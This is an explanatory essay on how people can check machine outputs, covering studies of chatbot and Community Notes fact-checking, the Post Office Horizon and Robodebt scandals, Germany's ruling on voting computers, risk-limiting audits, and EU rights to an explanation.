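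Changing the form of a question can expose errors that repeating it misses. Ding reordered the four options in 48 of the questions, and GPT-4.1's most frequent answer had the same content in every order for only 56 per cent of them. Some of its consistency had come from an option's position in the list. Users have to be careful when they reword a question, however, because the right answer may change too. For example, "taxes" might mean either rates or revenue.

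### Do people judge claims better with a machine's help?

The early evidence was discouraging. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people saw news headlines, some with ChatGPT's assessment of whether they were true. PsyPost reports that 2,159 people took part. On average, the assessments did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less.

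Chenglei Si and colleagues, also in 2023, compared ChatGPT's explanations with passages from a search program. People who read the explanations judged claims faster than people who read the passages, and about as accurately, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Both experiments used early models, which made more mistakes than current ones. A better model would give people fewer wrong explanations, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better at recognising the ones that remained.

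In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with a model's verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. With one click, people could open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. Two kinds of written explanation made no clear difference to these rates, although people who got an explanation were less likely to open all the documents.

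People in this experiment accepted far fewer wrong answers than those in Shaw and Nave's, who followed about 80 per cent of them. But the tasks were different, and "do more research" was an easy choice because nobody had to do the research. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents helped. In early trials, Warren and colleagues had asked whether each claim was true. People then concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the machine, so the researchers changed the question. This suggests that people with good evidence in front of them may not need the machine's verdict, though outside an experiment they would have to find the evidence first.

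*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for checking claims that rest on a table of figures. Readers can have a claim checked automatically, ask a chatbot about it, search the table or draw a chart. Twenty-two people used the extension on a news article that came with its data, and they tested the machine's conclusions mainly with charts. Some let the machine check a claim first and then confirmed its verdict themselves, some began with the data, and others used both side by side. Thinh and colleagues conclude that the machine's verdict should be a starting point for people's own checks. The study was small and exploratory, so it is better evidence of how people check claims than of how often they judge them correctly.

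The participants trusted the machine more when several tools agreed. That makes sense if one of the tools is a chart the reader has drawn from the data. Agreement between the automatic check and the chatbot is weaker evidence if both run on the same language model.

A later experiment had a more hopeful result. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) showed 1,592 people in the United States fact-checks by language models. The fact-checks affected the accuracy of people's beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when the researchers revealed that a verdict came from Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, people's reactions depended on their political party. This did not happen with Perplexity, a rival chatbot.

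### "Is this true?"

Users of X can call on Grok in public by tagging it in a reply to a post. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025. In about 18 per cent of them, the user asked Grok to verify something. Most users in the sample had called on Grok only once, and its replies usually reached few people.

To measure how accurate the replies are, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. In the latest version of the study, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. The machine may be nearly as good as a professional on such posts, or the posts may be too unclear for anybody to rate reliably. In an earlier version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating only 52.6 per cent of the time. In 13.6 per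 cent of cases, one rated a post true and the other rated it false, which would have warned a user who asked both.

For *Fact-check?* (2026), Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. Of the posts on which Grok gave a definite verdict, it called 51.4 per cent true. To test these verdicts, the researchers asked Perplexity about a sample of the posts. When Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. This agreement shows that Grok was not answering at random, but it cannot show how many posts both machines got wrong.

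Tests with known answers give very different results depending on the questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time. The test covered only ten claims, and NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Both tests used only false claims, so a chatbot that called every claim false would have got a perfect score. If about half of the posts that people ask Grok about are true, such a chatbot would have misled a large share of those people.

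Stanford HAI, a research institute, tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the day's news in February 2026. Many were right more than 90 per cent of the time on multiple-choice questions, but they did much worse when a question contained a slightly false assumption. This is a serious weakness in a fact-checker because people often ask about posts that get a detail wrong.

A chatbot can find a published fact-check and repeat its verdict, so testing it on claims that have already been checked shows little about how it would handle a new one. Full Fact has therefore been asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT questions just before publishing its own articles. The chatbots made multiple errors, including wrong answers about whether footage came from Iran or Israel, and Full Fact concluded that people can't rely on them for breaking news.

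### Notes that machines write and people rate

X also has a slower system, Community Notes, in which people have the final say. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

The program that decides this tries to explain every rating as a sum:

rating ≈ average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

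Suppose left-leaning raters have negative viewpoint scores and right-leaning raters have positive ones. If only the right-leaning raters like a note, the program can fit their ratings by giving the note a positive slant, and its helpfulness score stays low. If both sides like it, slant can't account for the ratings, so the program gives the note a high helpfulness score. X displays notes whose helpfulness score passes a threshold.

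Since September 2025, X has also let outsiders connect programs that write notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one and ran it for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all found the machine's notes more helpful on average, but X displayed only 13 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing, because X gave machines access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes get fewer ratings. Among volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the machine's notes scored slightly higher.

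These scores measure what raters find helpful, and a well-written note with a respectable source may please both sides and still be wrong. Raters also told the researchers that the machine's notes used more neutral language and cited better sources, which suggests the notes are accurate but doesn't prove it. Whether the ratings catch errors depends on how many raters open the sources, and many probably don't, as with chatbot answers.

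The largest note-writing program belongs to X's parent company, SpaceXAI. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work there, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the program wrote 52 per cent of the notes displayed in June 2026. It drafts several notes with two versions of Grok, and uses other models to pick out those that raters are likely to approve. It also deletes notes that are doing badly. This saves the volunteers time, but the company selects notes by how likely raters are to approve them, so a fault that raters tend to overlook will pass the selection too.

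### Speed, and who owns the checkers

Machines check posts much faster than people do. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok usually replied within about a minute. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts users asked Grok about ever displayed a Community Note, and half of those notes appeared more than seven hours after the first request. Miller and colleagues report that notes written by machines have helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86 per cent.

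Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes never does in public. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in Wack and Warren's sample were accurate, but X's rules keep such notes from being shown. In a collection of reports by 39 professional fact-checking organisations, only 8 per cent of verdicts were "true". Readers who doubt an accurate post would therefore get little help from Community Notes or professional fact-checkers.

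Checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance of an error, d the chance of finding it, L the loss it would cause and c the effort of checking. Using a second chatbot reduces c to a few seconds. For two leading models with an error correlation of 0.42, d is only about 0.52, because the second repeats 48 per cent of the first one's errors. But a voter with very little to gain from checking may still be willing to spend a few seconds on it, and would then find about half of the errors instead of none. This is a good reason to offer such tools, provided that people don't use them in place of better checks.

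People may already be contributing less to X's Community Notes because of Grok, the platform's AI chatbot. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on the three months after X introduced Grok. Requests for notes and the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the levels that earlier trends had predicted. The comparison can't rule out other causes, and the number of displayed notes has since grown. But X still displays a note only if human raters find it helpful, whether a person or a machine wrote it, so having fewer raters would weaken the system's only independent check.

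SpaceXAI now runs the network where a claim spreads, the chatbot that users ask about it, and the program that writes more than half of the displayed notes. A reader who sees a note under a post and then gets the same verdict from Grok may think she has two separate opinions, when both came from versions of the same model. Apart from her, the only people involved are the volunteers who rated the note. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42 per cent had only machine-written notes.

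Checking a chatbot's answer with another company's chatbot helps, but the measurements of shared errors suggest that it helps less than people might expect. People may also choose a checker for political reasons. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Two neighbours who disagree about a post could each consult a chatbot and become more certain of their own view.

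SpaceXAI publishes the notes, the ratings and the program that scores them, so Wack and Warren were able to find the lines of code that keep confirming notes off the site. They could not inspect Grok's verdicts in the same way. A user who wants to check a verdict has to start from the source it cites, but only 30 per cent of Grok's replies in their sample named a source or gave a link.

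## Who must prove the computer right: courts, public offices and elections

A user of X who doubts Grok's verdict can ignore it, but people have no such choice when they are accused of theft because a computer reports missing money, or when their government demands repayment of a debt that a program calculated. The law must then decide who has to produce evidence about the machine. English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless something suggests otherwise. Germany's highest court took the opposite approach to elections, ruling that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of a computerised vote for themselves.

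### The presumption in English law

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer document in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 also required them to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the document inaccurate.

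In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports the barrister Paul Marshall's view that the recommendation rested on the mistaken beliefs that operators can usually see when a computer has gone wrong and that most errors come from what operators type in. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the common-law presumption took its place the following year.

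The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. A defendant need only show that the software may have failed, and whoever relies on the evidence must then prove that it was working. But he needs some evidence to show this, and the records of a system's faults usually belong to the organisation that runs it.

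There were good reasons for dropping section 69. A modern fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents, and few courts could hear an engineer on each one. The section was also easier to satisfy than it looks. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could vouch for them without being a computer expert.

### Shortfalls in the Post Office's accounts

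In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesspeople, entered every sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If a sub-postmaster counted less, the accounts showed a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to cover it with their own money.

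Faults in Horizon could produce a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015, a sub-postmistress from Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record the arrival of 8,000 pounds in cash. The screen did not respond as she expected, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, adding 24,000 pounds that had never existed to the accounts. The High Court later examined the case, and also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

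The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. According to Solicitors Journal, it knew of bugs that sub-postmasters could not see, but did not disclose them to defendants. Defendants needed Fujitsu's list of known errors, the full record of transactions and the record of remote changes. Computer Weekly reports Marshall's explanation that, without these, they had to account for Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. Some had made matters worse by declaring cash they did not have, because they couldn't otherwise close their accounts and go on trading. Many of those pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a conviction for theft, so no court tested the evidence against them.

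Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports over 900 prosecutions, and Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the figure at around 1,000. The totals differ partly because some include cases that other bodies prosecuted. The High Court found Horizon unreliable in 2019. The Court of Appeal then quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Most claimants had never faced prosecution, but many had repaid money they did not owe.

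Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, argues that every large program contains bugs, so courts cannot presume that one is reliable (*Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). This doesn't quite follow, since a program with bugs may still be right nearly all the time. The problem with the presumption is how cases reach court. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and in a year the software invents a large shortfall in one branch in 1,000, while one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals. The software's figures are right for 99.9 per cent of branches. But the Post Office investigates only the 20 branches with shortfalls, of which ten have a thief and ten have a bug. A presumption based on how well the system usually works would be right in only half of those cases.

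### Whether a different rule would have helped

In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice attributes the miscarriages of justice mainly to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, not to the presumption. It says no change to the presumption could protect against a party that misleads the court.

Older cases lend this some support. Before Horizon, some branches used a simpler accounting program called Capture. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* concerns Narinder Aujla, who ran a branch in Dudley. His accounts began to show losses about a year after Capture arrived. The Post Office's helpline told him to roll the losses over to the next week, but the total grew each time. A court convicted him of theft in March 1998, when section 69 was still in force, and he spent four months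 in prison. In 1997, a computing consultancy working for Patricia Owen, an accused sub-postmistress, had found several faults in Capture that users would not necessarily notice. A court convicted her too. The Commission has now referred both cases to the Court of Appeal.

Section 69 therefore did not guarantee a fair trial. But the burden of proof still matters when the evidence is missing. Under the presumption, an organisation that says nothing about its software's faults wins by default. If it had to show that the software worked, a witness would have to say so in court, where the defence could ask about past faults. The rule also affects defendants who never go to trial, because they have to consider their chances of winning when deciding whether to plead guilty.

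The ministry's call for evidence ran from January to April 2025. The ministry proposed that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or plagiarism detectors' results, but not what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed leaving out breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result too. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

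Parliament has discussed two alternatives in the meantime. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back, arguing that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported her proposal. Chakrabarti withdrew it and proposed a more flexible amendment in March, which would not have required the prosecution to prove the accuracy of every phone bill. Courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

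She withdrew the second amendment as well. Lord Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how the courts run cases. According to Parallel Parliament, he also said her letter to him had described France, Germany and India as all stricter about computer evidence, and remarked that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The amendments to the Criminal Procedure Rules that took effect on 5 October 2026 did not change the parts on expert evidence and hearsay, and the presumption still stands.

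Another member of the Lords, Baroness Kidron, asked how somebody harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament). PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that learning programs make the presumption harder to rebut. One reason is that a defendant may have no bug to find. A program that is right 95 per cent of the time is working as its makers intended even when it gives a wrong answer.

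American judges have been considering a rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert testimony, whether or not the machine was "working". Those standards include sufficient data and reliable methods. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 (reprinted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*) would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence from a person would require one. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The American Bar Association opposes the rule because it thinks the existing rules on experts already cover such evidence. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the committee in charge decided in May 2026 to gather more opinions before going further.

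### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which looked for people who had not reported income they earned while receiving benefits. Its computer program did exactly what its designers had asked, and it caused great harm. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only income over a longer period, often a whole year. The program spread that income evenly over the fortnights and used the result to calculate what the person's benefit should have been.

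A simplified example shows what could go wrong. A benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above 100 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. A woman works for 13 fortnights, earning 2,000 dollars in each, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. She receives 13 × 500 = 6,500 dollars and is entitled to all of it.

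Her income for the year is 26,000 dollars, or 1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Somebody who really earned 1,000 dollars would be entitled to

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50 dollars

a fortnight. The program therefore calculates that she should have had 13 × 50 = 650 dollars, and that she owes the government 5,850.

Averaging gives the right answer if a person earned the same amount every fortnight. It can favour people whose earnings vary only a little. It fails worst for those who move in and out of work, the people unemployment benefits are meant to help.

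Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch would often ask the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the agency instead wrote to the recipient, asking her to confirm or correct the figures. She might have to find payslips or bank statements from several years earlier. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find them, the agency used the average. It could also add a 10 per cent fee. At its height, Robodebt sent out about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously looked into in a year.

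Australian law did not require her to disprove the debt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that the agency had to prove a debt existed and that an average did not prove it. The agency did not appeal the rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients kept paying without hearing of them. The government did not concede the point in court until November 2019. By then it had claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 430,000 people. In 2023 the royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal".

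A rule like section 69 would not have helped these people, because the computer was operating properly and nobody had misused it. The mistake was in the instruction to average. A recipient who knew nothing about computers could have understood the mistake if the letter had shown her the calculation.

### Votes that citizens can check

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, 39 voting districts used voting computers, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). A voter pressed a button, and the machine stored the vote in electronic memory and printed the totals at the end of the day. Two voters, the political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, complained. On 3 March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using these machines had been unconstitutional.

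The court based its ruling on the principle that elections are public, which its summary, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), derives from democracy, the republic and the rule of law. Large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes considerable effort and is likely to be detected, whereas an error or manipulation in a voting machine's software is hard to see and can affect many votes. The court therefore required that citizens be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge.

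A printed total does not meet this requirement, because it only repeats what the machine has calculated. The court also rejected official testing as a substitute, whether officials tested sample machines or the ones voters would use. Hardwig and Goldman would let a layman rely on qualified testers in most matters, as nearly everyone does when boarding an aeroplane. Elections differ because the officials who would vouch for the machines work for a government that the vote could remove from power. Hardwig allowed a layman to refuse to defer to experts with a stake in the outcome.

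The court considered that the machines prevent voters from spoiling a ballot by accident and don't miscount through tiredness. It held that these advantages could not justify giving up every means of retracing the vote. Ballot secrecy and speed didn't justify it either. The constitution doesn't require a result on the same evening, and German officials usually have a provisional one within hours anyway.

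Paper elections can meet the court's test even though few Germans could explain how votes become seats in the Bundestag and no voter can watch more than one polling station. Anyone who learns the seat formula can apply it to the published totals and check the official result. A voter who watches only her own station can rely on thousands of strangers from rival parties to watch the others.

The court's treatment of the 2005 result is harder to defend. It let the election stand partly because there were no indications that any machine had malfunctioned or that anyone could have manipulated one. But it had just found that an error in such a machine would be difficult to recognise, so the lack of indications was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* reports that hackers in the Netherlands tampered with similar machines in 2006 and made one play chess. The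 court's better reason was that voters had elected the parliament in good faith under rules nobody had yet declared invalid, and dissolving it would have done more damage than any likely error.

The ruling did not forbid all electronic voting. The court mentioned machines that also record each vote in some other way. On the day of the judgment, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Bingo Voting Increases Security of Voting Machines* (2009) presented another option. In Bingo Voting, officials prepare a stock of random numbers for each candidate, one for every voter. A voter's receipt shows a fresh random number beside the candidate she chose and a number taken from the stock beside each of the others. After the election, the count of numbers left in a candidate's stock equals his votes. Voters can check that their receipts are on a public list, but the receipts do not reveal how they voted.

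The arithmetic is simple, but the voter has to trust a special device to produce truly random numbers and cryptography to stop anyone from altering the stocks in secret. A citizen without specialist knowledge probably could not examine either.

### Software independence and audits

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Wack of the US standards institute NIST proposed a more limited requirement in 2006. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome of the election. The software may contain faults, as long as any fault that alters the result leaves evidence that somebody could find. If officials can also use that evidence to recover the right result without holding a new election, the system is strongly software-independent.

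Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner have both properties. The German machines had neither, because the only record of a vote was the one their software wrote. Some American machines let voters choose on a screen and then print a ballot for them to read, but this helps only if they read it. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues tested such machines in a mock election in 2020 and had them print one wrong choice on every ballot. When nobody prompted the voters to check, only 40 per cent looked over the printout and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

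Even a good paper record exposes an error only if somebody compares it with the machine's count. A full recount is expensive, so the statistician Philip Stark and others developed the risk-limiting audit, which limits the chance of letting a wrong result stand to a fixed maximum, called the risk limit. The following example shows how one version works with a risk limit of 5 per cent, in an election with 100,000 ballots where the scanners counted 55,000 votes for A and 45,000 for B.

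1. **Officials secure the paper.** They confirm that they have all 100,000 ballots and can find any one of them.
2. **They publish the machine's reading of each ballot.** They must do this before the draw, so that nobody can adjust the readings of the ballots in the sample afterwards.
3. **They work out how many errors a false result would need.** A's lead is 10,000. A ballot for B that the scanner misread as a vote for A widens the lead by two votes, so at least 5,000 ballots, or 5 per cent, must be wrong if A did not really win.
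4. **They draw ballots at random.** They can roll dice in public to start the draw. If A did not really win, each ballot drawn has at least a 5 per cent chance of exposing an error. The chance that n ballots in a row expose none is at most 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5 per cent when n is 59.
5. **People read the 59 ballots and compare them with the machine's readings.** If all 59 match, the audit ends. If any does not, this simple version goes straight to a full count by hand, which replaces the machine's result if it differs.

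In practice, auditors use formulas that tolerate a few harmless mismatches and need slightly more ballots. Some scanners can't supply a reading for each ballot. In those cases, officials draw a sample of ballots and check whether it shows A's lead, much as an opinion poll would. This method needs far more ballots, and the figures given for it are averages that assume the reported result is exactly right.

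| Winner's lead | Comparing single ballots | Polling the ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | about 600 |
| 2% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 1% | 598 | about 60,000 |

The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots the auditors need to check. Fifty-nine would also be enough for a 10 per cent lead among ten million voters. The risk limit holds whatever caused the error, so the auditors don't need to know anything about the software.

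The method can't detect ballots that somebody removed or replaced before the audit, so the first step is essential. It also falls a little short of the German standard, because although anyone can watch a person read a ballot and compare it with a list, a citizen needs some probability theory to see why 59 ballots are enough.

### A few people who check for everyone

An election audit protects voters who take no part in it, and people checking on their own can also protect those who don't check. Suppose 5,000 people receive the same wrong output, such as a table on a public website, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking it. The chance that nobody checks is 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or 0.7 per cent, so the chance that at least one person does is 99.3 per cent. That person protects the others if she tells them and they believe her.

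This also depends on how reliable the checks are, whether people report what they find, and how likely each person is to check. If a check finds the error only 60 per cent of the time, the chance that somebody finds it is 95 per cent. If also only one in ten of those who find it report it, the chance that the others hear of it drops to 26 per cent. People may also check less because they expect others to do it. If each of the 5,000 people has a 1 in 5,000 chance of checking, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody does.

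Many of Horizon's thousands of users noticed that something was wrong. But the Post Office's helpline told sub-postmasters who called that nobody else was having such problems, so each of them had to argue alone. This began to change in 2009, when Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters and others recognised their own. Similarly, Carney had checked Robodebt and found the error, but his rulings were unpublished, so only the people whose cases he heard benefited.

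A chatbot answers each person in a private conversation, so someone who discovers an error protects only herself. If 5,000 people each get a different wrong answer, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking it, on average five will discover their errors. Even if the chatbot gives thousands of carers the same out-of-date earnings limit, a carer who finds the right figure doesn't know who the others are. She can report the mistake to the company, but the others will learn of it only if the company acts.

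### Rights to an explanation

The law can also help people check decisions that concern only them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". She and Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, disagreed about what that phrase meant, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice as C-203/22.

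The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

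Suppose the company tells her that she would have passed if its records had shown one address in the past three years instead of four. She can check those records against where she has lived. If they are wrong, she can have them corrected and contest the decision. If they are right, she knows what counted against her, but she still can't tell whether people who move often really fail to pay their phone bills. Checking that would take data on thousands of other customers, which she has no right to see. The ruling also doesn't help people who ask a chatbot about politics, since the chatbot has made no decision about them.

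Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required organisations that supply or use AI to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with encouragement from governments. Both versions concern staff, and neither gives members of the public a right to training.

Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that assess job applicants, borrowers and claimants of public benefits. Their makers must design them so that the person overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override the output. But awareness may not help much, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after a lesson about over-reliance.

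Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once Article 14 applies, officials may be readier to overrule the machine, which may benefit a claimant, but the article does not let the claimant examine the machine's recommendation herself. Ordinary chatbots do not generally count as high-risk, so the article does not help a voter who asks one about a minister.
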